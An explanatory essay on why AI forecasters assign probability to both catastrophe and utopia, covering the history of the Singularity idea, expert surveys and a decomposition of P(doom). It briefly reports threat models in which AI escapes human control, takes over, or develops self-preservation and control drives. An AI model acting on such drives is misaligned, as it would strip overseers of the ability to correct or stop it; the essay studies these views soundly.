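# Expecting both catastrophe and utopia from AI: the shared premise and whether the probabilities add up

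## Doom, the Singularity and what it means to forecast them

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could soon destroy humanity, and often the same people think it could soon end most disease and poverty. At a conference in Washington in September 2025, for example, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for his "P(doom)", the industry's shorthand for the probability that AI ends in disaster. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

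Amodei has for years both feared AI and been enthusiastic about it, although these attitudes usually belong to opposing camps. In an interview with Fortune (2023), he guessed that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. He also objects to being called a pessimist. He told Fortune (2025) that the cure rate for the illness that killed his father in 2006 rose from 50% to roughly 95% within the next three or four years, and he sees AI as the way to make such cures arrive sooner.

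A further belief, about how powerful AI will be, connects the two numbers. In a January 2026 essay previewed in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Someone who believes this expects the future to differ enormously from the present, for better or worse. Those who fear doom and those who hope for utopia share the premise that AI will soon be powerful enough to remake the world. This premise has two parts: imminence (such AI comes soon) and magnitude (its effects will be extreme). Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that public debate routinely skips the question of whether advanced AI will transform society at all, which comes before the question of whether it will help or harm.

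### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. Both terms describe what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, which must be at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A company might therefore build AGI and find that laws, costs or public resistance keep it from changing much for decades.

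Doom means human extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI. Disempowerment means that people survive but lose the ability to decide their own future. P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to doom. People use the word loosely, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls it a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from people using powerful AI as a weapon to AI systems escaping human control. A figure's meaning can also change when others cite it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites Amodei's figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. He was asked about the destruction of humanity, but his quoted answer mentions neither extinction nor a date.

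A utopian outcome is a lasting future in which AI has brought abundance, health and freedom far beyond today's. A middle outcome is any future that is neither doom nor utopia. This category is very wide and includes a world in which AI is about as important as the internet, a world where great wealth and great misery exist side by side, and any world in which transformative AI has not arrived by the date in question.

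Forecasts about AI can easily overlook the outcomes between catastrophe and utopia. The essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* describes, and disagrees with, what it calls the standard story on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk took shape. In that story, someone creates an incredibly powerful AI in the fairly near future. If its makers have not solved the "alignment problem" (roughly, how to make an AI pursue the goals people want it to), everyone dies. If they have, the result is close to utopia. The essay acknowledges that this is an extreme simplification, but the story does illustrate a forecast with no middle outcome.

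### From the intelligence explosion to the Singularity

The expectation is much older than the AI industry. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to a 1951 lecture by the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He thought that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they could think, and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control".

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing, proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, as long as it was "docile enough"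 to explain how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

People who quote Good often leave out the proviso, as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the dangers of AI. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote, during the Cold War, that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early. By 1998 he still expected an intelligence explosion but had changed his mind about what it would do to people. Barrat found that in biographical notes for an award that year, Good returned to the sentence and suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

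The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a model breaks down. The mathematician John von Neumann had applied it to technological progress by the 1950s, and Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, later made it popular. In a 1983 magazine column, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then reach a turning point, he wrote, as hard to see beyond as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

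Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected the technology for superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Computers or large networks might become superhumanly intelligent, or people might, through close connection with machines or through biology. He did not think governments could stop it, because each step brought such a large economic and military advantage that a country banning the research would only ensure that someone else got there first.

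Vinge admitted that he did not know whether to welcome the Singularity. Humans might go physically extinct, and he thought that was perhaps not the scariest possibility. He also imagined human-like minds serving as components inside larger machines. In the best case, people might become their own successors and live for as long as the universe lasts. Even that disturbed him, because a mind that grew forever would eventually have little in common with the person it started as. He wrote that the new era "fits many of our happiest dreams" from one angle, but looks a lot like his worst case from another. He also described a middle outcome, in which the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers supposed, or thinking machines were impossible. Progress in hardware would then level off and nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge guessed that people would see that world as a golden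 age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

### From the Singularity Institute to warnings of extinction

In 1991 the futurist Mark Potts coined the word "Singularitarian" for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. The word quickly narrowed to mean someone who expects a technological singularity fairly soon and thinks that people can and should make it go well. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to its widest audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. He repeated both dates in 2024. As Fisher and Severini explain, Kurzweil accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, but he argues that a faster-growing one takes over each time, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating.

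The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out principles for the movement in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), which described the Singularity as a secular event, possible and good for the world, that Singularitarians work to bring about. That year he also founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the development of AI, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Transformer's review of his most recent book describes the young Yudkowsky as captivated by the technological and social progress that a superhuman mind could bring.

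Within about eight months, Yudkowsky began to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned from how to build powerful AI to how to build AI that stays friendly to people. The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and followed him in concentrating on risks, though from 2006 it also organized an annual Singularity Summit. It sold the conference and its own name in December 2012, and a month later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By early 2024 MIRI had concluded that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis about superintelligence built with current methods.

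An organization founded to hasten the Singularity came to campaign for a halt. Its founder still believed that superhuman AI was possible and would change everything, but like Good, he had revised his view of what would follow. His warnings did not deter everyone. Transformer notes that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was an avid reader of Yudkowsky, and that Yudkowsky introduced two founders of the AI company DeepMind to their first major backer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once remarked that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Readers whom Yudkowsky persuaded that AI would be immensely powerful could become alarmed or decide to start a company.

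### The probability needed to compare forecasts

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. Suppose that a commuter wonders whether tomorrow's train will be late. She thinks there is a 20% chance of snow. If it snows, she gives the train a 60% chance of being late, and if it does not, 10%. These last two figures are conditional probabilities: each says how likely one thing is on the assumption that another is true. To get her overall credence that the train will be late, she weights each conditional probability by the chance that its condition holds and adds the results:

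P(late) = P(snow) × P(late if snow) + P(no snow) × P(late if no snow)
= 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20

This is the law of total probability. Her overall credence is 20%, well below the 60% that she would give on a snowy morning.

Two outcomes are mutually exclusive if they cannot both happen, as a train cannot be both late and on time. Credences in mutually exclusive outcomes can total at most 100%, and they must total exactly 100% when the outcomes cover every possibility. A commuter who gives "late" 20% therefore has 80% left for everything else, including a cancellation. Credences that obey these rules are coherent. Amodei's 25% for "badly" and 75% for "well" are coherent if the two outcomes exclude each other. Swapping the two numbers would also be coherent, so coherence does not determine which pair is closer to the truth.

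The same arithmetic separates two questions that people often run together when they ask for a P(doom). "Doom if AGI arrives" is a conditional probability, like the chance of a late train if it snows. "Doom by 2050" is an overall probability with a deadline, and it depends on whether AGI arrives at all:

P(doom by 2050) = P(AGI by 2050) × P(doom by 2050 if AGI by 2050) + P(no AGI by 2050) × P(doom by 2050 if no AGI by 2050)

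The second half of the sum is usually small, since weaker AI has fewer ways to end or disempower humanity. If we set it at zero for simplicity, a person who gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2050, and doom a 20% chance of following by then, ends up with an 18% chance of doom by 2050. So does a person who gives AGI only a 30% chance of arriving but doom a 60% chance of following. They disagree about both how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be, yet reach the same total. The two questions also differ in timing. If AGI arrived in 2049 and disaster followed in 2060, that disaster would count under the first question but not the second.

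Published figures include both kinds. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, gave a P(doom) of 50% if someone creates superintelligence. A month earlier Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Irving's higher number does not show that he is more worried about the next ten years, because he did not say how likely superintelligence is to arrive in that time.

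Deadlines are also easy to misquote. Hubinger's forecast covers the decade ending in September 2036, but *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) restates his figure as the chance of destruction by 2030. This cuts the period by more than half and makes the forecast much more alarming.

In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford draws on the work of the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock to explain why such details matter. A useful forecast, he writes, names an event that observers can check and a date by which to check it. Extinction is a poor fit because nobody would be left to check. Forecasting smaller disasters as well is a partial remedy. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a dashboard on which AI models estimate the chances of AI-caused losses of various sizes, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds. Harford reports that these models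 put the chance of AI killing about a billion people, which would fall short of doom as defined here, at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

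## How many forecasters give weight to both outcomes

A person's P(doom) doesn't indicate how likely they think a utopian outcome is. Someone who gives doom a 20% chance might give utopia 70%, or might put the other 80% on a future much like the present. To find out how many people take both outcomes seriously, researchers have to ask the same people about both, and they rarely do.

### A survey of 2,778 AI researchers

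In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the largest survey to ask about good and bad outcomes together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues. AI Impacts emailed about 18,500 working addresses and offered $50 for taking part. The invitation described the survey only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong views on the subject. About 15% replied.

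AI Impacts told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. This means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help, which is a higher bar than AGI. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity:

- extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing)
- on balance good
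- more or less neutral
- on balance bad
- extremely bad (for example, human extinction)

All the answers are conditional probabilities, since respondents had to assume that the AI exists.

Of the 2,704 people who answered, 64% gave some probability to both extremes. This is the most direct evidence that the pattern is common, but weak evidence of strong belief, because the 64% includes anyone who gave just 1% to each extreme. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%. For an extremely good outcome, the median was 10% and the mean 23%, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on LessWrong. A mean so far above the median indicates that a minority gave the best outcome a very high probability.

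On average, respondents put a combined 32% on the two extremes and 68% on the three categories in between. Even assuming machines that outperform people at everything, these researchers mostly expected something less dramatic than catastrophe or rapid flourishing. Few of them can have given no weight to the middle outcomes, as in the LessWrong "standard story".

About 68% of respondents were net optimists, meaning that they thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48.4% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, while 58.6% of net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. A 5% chance of something like human extinction is a grave risk by ordinary standards, so many people who expected AI to turn out well did not dismiss the danger.

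How many respondents gave a substantial probability to both extremes? The other published figures narrow it down:

- 57.8% gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome.
- At least 50% gave 10% or more to an extremely good outcome, since 10% was the median.

These shares add up to 107.8%, so at least 7.8% of respondents must have done both, and as many as 57.8% could have. If we require at least 10% for each extreme, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 38%, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The survey therefore supports the claim that most AI researchers rule out neither extreme, but it doesn't establish that most consider both likely.

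The categories also differ from doom and utopia. To check what people had in mind, AI Impacts asked some respondents about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is very close to doom. The medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Grace and colleagues think this suggests that most of the probability on "extremely bad" was for such outcomes. They describe no similar check for "extremely good". A respondent who expected a few decades of fast growth and better medicine could reasonably have chosen that category without expecting a lasting utopia. The survey is therefore a better guide to credence in doom than in utopia.

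### The same question since 2012

Earlier surveys used versions of the five-way question. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) put it to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) used it in 2016 with researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) did the same in 2019. The first paper reports means and the other two report medians, so the table gives both for the 2023 results.

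| Survey | Respondents | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medians** | | | | | | |
| 2016, Grace and colleagues | 352 | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 373 | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 2% |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2,704 | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| **Means** | | | | | | |
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |
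| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2,704 | 23% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 9% |

The medians in a row do not total 100%, because the middle answer in each column can come from a different person.

In every survey, respondents gave some weight to both ends of the scale and more to the good end. The median for an extremely good outcome halved between 2016 and 2023, while the median for an extremely bad one dipped and then recovered. These shifts are weak evidence of a change in opinion because the surveys defined the AI differently. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply. In 2019, most respondents considered machines that could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

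The 2022 and 2023 surveys are easier to compare, since AI Impacts ran both with nearly identical questions. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047. As a group, they came to expect such AI sooner without becoming more pessimistic about its effects.

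Müller and Bostrom's results also show how much the answers depend on the group. They surveyed attendees of AGI conferences in Oxford, attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level.

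| Group | Median chance of such machines within 30 years | Extremely good (mean) | Extremely bad (mean) | Both extremes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 90% | 28% | 24% | 52% |
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 60% | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| Greek AI association | 55% | 31% | 6% | 37% |
| Most-cited authors | 50% | 20% | 8% | 28% |

The group most convinced that AI would become vastly superhuman gave the most weight to the extremes, and the least convinced group gave the least. The AGI enthusiasts were both more worried and more hopeful than the most-cited authors. This pattern is only suggestive, because there were just four groups and two had fewer than 30 respondents. Müller and Bostrom had also organized the philosophy conference and one of the Oxford conferences, so many of those respondents knew who was asking.

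### Newer surveys ask about one outcome at a time

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in the group's October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods, the survey's leader, Katja Grace, still described the results as "coming soon". The newest published answers to the five-way question therefore appear to be from October 2023. They predate most of the AI systems now in use, so they are a better guide to opinion in 2023 than to opinion now.

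The Forecasting Research Institute has the most active panel of human forecasters. It regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026, in which the panel estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI will rank with agriculture as a technology of the millennium, and an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans. Together, these give roughly a one-in-three chance of transformative AI by 2040.

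Silver's scale measures the size of an effect, not whether it is good or bad. In response to a separate question, 57.5% of experts expected AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. This figure is a share of experts, not a probability, and it groups those who expect modest gains with any who expect utopia.

The panel has considered both kinds of extreme, but in different rounds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round in which members estimated the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The next round, described in the Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, dealt with benefits such as a ten-year jump in life expectancy. The benefit forecasts concern a world of rapid AI progress, so one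 can't simply add them to the catastrophe figures. The Institute could still learn something about how many members give weight to both outcomes by matching each person's answers across rounds. It has already matched answers for 264 experts and superforecasters to see how their views of AI's importance changed.

Some of the panel's other numbers are easy to misread as probabilities. One question asked experts to predict what share of panelists would later choose a given scenario. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. The Institute corrected its report after a reader pointed this out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum.

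*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, reviews a smaller survey of forecasters, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Three-quarters of the respondents gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, about twice the share among AI researchers in 2023. The review describes the respondents as roughly "junior AI professionals" with views that are fairly common in the AI safety community. People may join that community because they already expect powerful AI soon and fear it, so the survey can't show that one belief leads to the other.

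### Who chooses to answer

These surveys all depend on who agrees to take part. About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply, and those interested in AI's long-term effects may have been more likely to respond. In the peer-reviewed version of the study, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups replied at similar rates. This makes a large bias from characteristics such as region less likely, but it cannot rule out a bias from opinions that nobody measured beforehand.

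People who choose to attend a talk about AI doom can give much higher estimates of the risk than AI researchers do. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the talk and the discussion that followed. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Published AI researchers gave a median of 5% in answer to a very similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares had told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the estimates. They did not ask for the probability of a good outcome, so listeners who thought utopia was the main alternative to doom could not record that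 view.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at the beliefs behind such numbers. He surveyed 111 people with graduate-level training or professional experience in machine learning, about 10% of those he emailed, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers fell into two clusters:

- **AI as a controllable tool.** These respondents tended to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner.
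- **AI as an uncontrollable agent.** These respondents expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

Field did not ask respondents for the probability of any outcome, and agreement with a statement is a poor substitute. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the danger is real but exaggerated could reasonably do so, whether their P(doom) is 1% or 10%.

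People can be unworried about AI for different reasons. In the survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Someone who thinks AGI is remote has little reason to expect either doom or utopia soon, while someone who trusts the off switch can dismiss doom and still hope for enormous benefits. Both could give a low P(doom), so that figure alone doesn't show which view a person holds.

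Field suggests that some of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. In his survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. Respondents who knew less about such ideas tended to be less concerned, but that could also be because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Respondents' views barely changed after they read short passages that included arguments that AI is dangerous. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample through the fellowship program that funded the study.

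### Public figures who give one number or two

Prominent people rarely divide 100% among the possible outcomes, as the survey respondents had to. Amodei came close, giving 25% to a bad outcome and 75% to things going "really, really well". Taken literally, that leaves nothing for a middle outcome, to which the average AI researcher in 2023 gave two-thirds. Amodei may have meant his phrase to include some futures that fall short of utopia.

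At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, Elon Musk said he probably agreed with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. He added that the likely good scenario outweighed the bad one, but he did not say how good or how probable it would be.

Altman has described both extremes without giving a probability for either. In an interview with the newsletter StrictlyVC in January 2023, he called the good case almost too good to imagine and the bad case "lights out for all of us". Four months later, as Kestin and Soares recount, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and all three companies continued to build more powerful systems.

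Hinton, who also signed the statement, told BBC radio in December 2024 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades. Two months earlier, on the day he won the Nobel Prize in Physics, he had compared AI's likely effect to that of the Industrial Revolution. He said it would be wonderful in many respects, including health care, and that people also needed to worry about it getting out of control, but he gave no probability for the benefits.

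Statements like these show that some influential people hold both expectations, but not how many others do. Journalists seek out famous people with striking views, and heads of AI companies have a commercial interest in people believing the technology will be immensely powerful.

Many well-known forecasts give a probability only for doom. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Yampolskiy's number leaves at most 1% for utopia. LeCun's sets almost no limit on it, since someone who gives doom no chance could expect utopia or could expect AI to change little. Hubinger's and Irving's forecasts also leave the chance of utopia unclear. Irving's 50% for doom, for example, does not show how much of the other 50% he would give to utopia.

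## How one premise raises both probabilities

Doom and utopia are opposites, but both depend on AI remaking the world. Someone who expects AI to change little in the coming decades will therefore consider both very unlikely. If that person comes to expect AI to remake the world but is unsure how things will turn out, their probabilities for both can rise.

### The probability-sum argument

The argument splits a forecast into three probabilities. Take a deadline, such as 2050, and ask a forecaster:

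- How likely is transformative AI to arrive by then? Call this t.
- If it arrives, how likely is an extreme outcome, meaning either doom or utopia? Call this e.
- If the outcome is extreme, how likely is it to be doom? Call this b, for "bad".

Multiplying the answers gives the two credences:

P(doom) = t × e × b
P(utopia) = t × e × (1 − b)

Every extreme outcome is either doom or utopia, so b disappears when we add the two lines:

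P(doom) + P(utopia) = t × e

We can call this total s. Anything that raises s while leaving b alone raises both credences in the same proportion.

The formulas have no term for doom without transformative AI, because AI that wiped out humanity would by definition have changed the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The same is true of AI that brought about a utopia. P(doom) here covers any disaster that follows from transformative AI arriving by 2050, even if the disaster comes later, so it is slightly broader than the chance of doom by 2050.

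Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, both think that if AI leads to an extreme outcome, there is a 30% chance it will be doom. Ruth is nearly certain that transformative AI will arrive by 2050 and thinks an extreme outcome is likely. Omar doubts that it will arrive, and puts the chance of an extreme outcome at 50% if it does.

| | t | e | b | P(doom) | P(utopia) | Middle outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
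| Ruth | 90% | 80% | 30% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 28% |
| Omar | 10% | 50% | 30% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 95% |

Ruth and Omar agree completely about how extreme outcomes divide between doom and utopia, but both of Ruth's credences are about fourteen times Omar's. Most of that gap comes from t, which is nine times higher for Ruth, while her e is only 1.6 times higher. Someone who heard only their figures for doom might take Ruth for the pessimist, or for the optimist if they heard only the figures for utopia.

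### Earlier versions of the idea

"Probability-sum argument" is a descriptive label, not an established name. Several authors have come close to the argument, but nobody appears to have published it in this form, so the formulas above are a reconstruction.

*Five Worlds of AI*, an April 2023 blog post by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, sorts possible futures with nearly the same three questions. The first is whether AI "runs out of steam". If it does, the result is AI-Fizzle, in which AI disappoints people much as nuclear power did. If it doesn't, the next question is whether civilization continues in a recognizable form. If so, AI brings a change like the Industrial Revolution, and the result is either the mostly pleasant Futurama or the oppressive AI-Dystopia. If not, the result is either Singularia, where AIs act as benevolent gods toward people, or Paperclipalypse, where they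 drive humanity extinct out of hostility or indifference.

Aaronson and Barak declined to assign probabilities to their five worlds. In the comments, a reader named Matt observed that some people who worry about AI are choosing between Futurama and AI-Dystopia, while others are choosing between Singularia and Paperclipalypse, and that neither camp expects AI to fizzle. In the terms used here, both camps have a high t but disagree about e.

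In the forecasting site Metaculus' later question, *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), 245 forecasters gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3% by 2050. Futurama and AI-Dystopia are transformative without being extreme, and together they take 56.2%, which leaves at most 43.8% for Singularia and Paperclipalypse combined. As a group, these forecasters think that AI will probably transform the world and that the result will probably be neither doom nor utopia. But the boundary between the worlds is blurry, and Aaronson and Barak noted that some people might see Futurama where others see AI-Dystopia.

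The closest formal precedent is an economics paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), which considers how investors would behave if they expected transformative AI. In the paper, "aligned" AI pushes world economic growth above 30% a year, and "unaligned" AI causes human extinction. People who expect to be either vastly richer or dead have little reason to save now. Both expectations therefore reduce the money available to lend, which raises real interest rates (interest rates after inflation).

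A textbook formula known as the Ramsey rule shows how the two expectations combine:

r = ρ + δ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of death, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, adding three percentage points to either yearly growth or yearly extinction risk raises the interest rate by three points. An observer who saw only the higher rate could not tell whether investors expected faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

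Share prices are harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues explain that the prospect of rapid growth might raise them, while the prospect of extinction would lower them. Even the effect of rapid growth is unclear, because it also raises interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. Interest rates respond to the chance of an extreme outcome, much as s does, but share prices also depend on which extreme investors expect.

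Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and inflation forecasts covering 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. But they aimed to use markets to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, and did not apply the reasoning to the probabilities one person assigns to doom and utopia.

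Other authors describe the shared premise without turning it into probabilities. Fisher and Severini use the term "transformationalists" for experts who disagree about whether AGI will be a blessing or a curse but agree that it is approaching. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council likewise describes AI optimists and "doomers" as both expecting a Singularity but disagreeing about what comes after it.

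### Separating imminence from magnitude

The shared premise has two parts, imminence (t in the formulas) and magnitude (e), and a person can accept either without the other. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer and grantmaker, separates both from the question of whether the change will be good or bad. He argues that the sooner transformative AI might come, the more important it is to think now about making the change go well.

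Two people can reach similar totals for opposite reasons. Suppose one forecaster thinks transformative AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2050, but only a 5% chance of leading to an extreme outcome if it does. Another thinks it has a 5% chance of arriving by then, and a 90% chance of leading to an extreme outcome if it does. Both have an s of 4.5%, so neither can assign much probability to doom or utopia. If we remove the deadline and both are certain that transformative AI will arrive eventually, s rises to 5% for the first forecaster, who doubted that the outcome would be extreme, and to 90% for the second, who doubted that AI would arrive soon.

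Every forecast therefore depends on how large AI's effects will be, but only forecasts with a deadline also depend on how soon those effects arrive. The phrase "AI skeptic" doesn't distinguish doubts about size from doubts about timing. Someone who thinks transformative AI is a century away may be as frightened and as hopeful about the long run as anyone in Silicon Valley.

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a Forecasting Research Institute project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, to find out why people concerned about AI risk and people skeptical of it disagreed. They brought together 11 people from each group, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median skeptic put in 80 hours.

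| Median forecast | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, which is close to AGI. The two groups gave it almost the same chance of arriving by 2100, so disagreement about whether it will arrive cannot explain the large gap between their estimates of catastrophe. Dividing the second row of the table by the first gives a rough chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives, which is about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group. The second figure is about 170 times the first, though both are ratios of medians and may not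 match any one person's view.

The last row complicates this picture. The skeptics expected capable machines this century but did not expect them to replace humans as the main force in the world for another four centuries. Some argued that causing severe harm would also require strong physical abilities, or that a "long tail" of tasks would still need people. The disagreement is about magnitude if t refers to AGI, because the groups agree about t but differ over what AGI would do by 2100. It is about imminence if t refers to AI becoming the dominant force, because the groups' estimates of t then differ by 405 years.

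Extending the deadline to 1,000 years narrowed the gap to 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues also used a broader list of harms for that question, including the loss of half the human population and very low well-being, so the longer period does not explain all of the convergence. Still, the skeptics evidently saw danger in AI but spread it over many centuries, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100. The project was about risks, so it does not show whether the concerned group also had higher hopes for AI.

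Experts on AI's economic effects disagree mainly about magnitude too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that the spread in experts' forecasts came more from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from different beliefs about the pace of AI progress. Even when the experts assumed rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many mental and physical tasks, they forecast annual US growth of only about 4%. Chow and colleagues' aligned AI would produce growth of more than 30%.

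Opinions about how soon advanced AI will arrive and how large its effects will be can also change separately. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers moved their forecasts for machines that outperform people at every task to earlier dates, yet Grace and colleagues found that the average probabilities they gave to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes both fell slightly. Researchers' views on an intelligence explosion hardly changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance to explosive technological progress within two years of such machines, and an 80% chance within 30 years.

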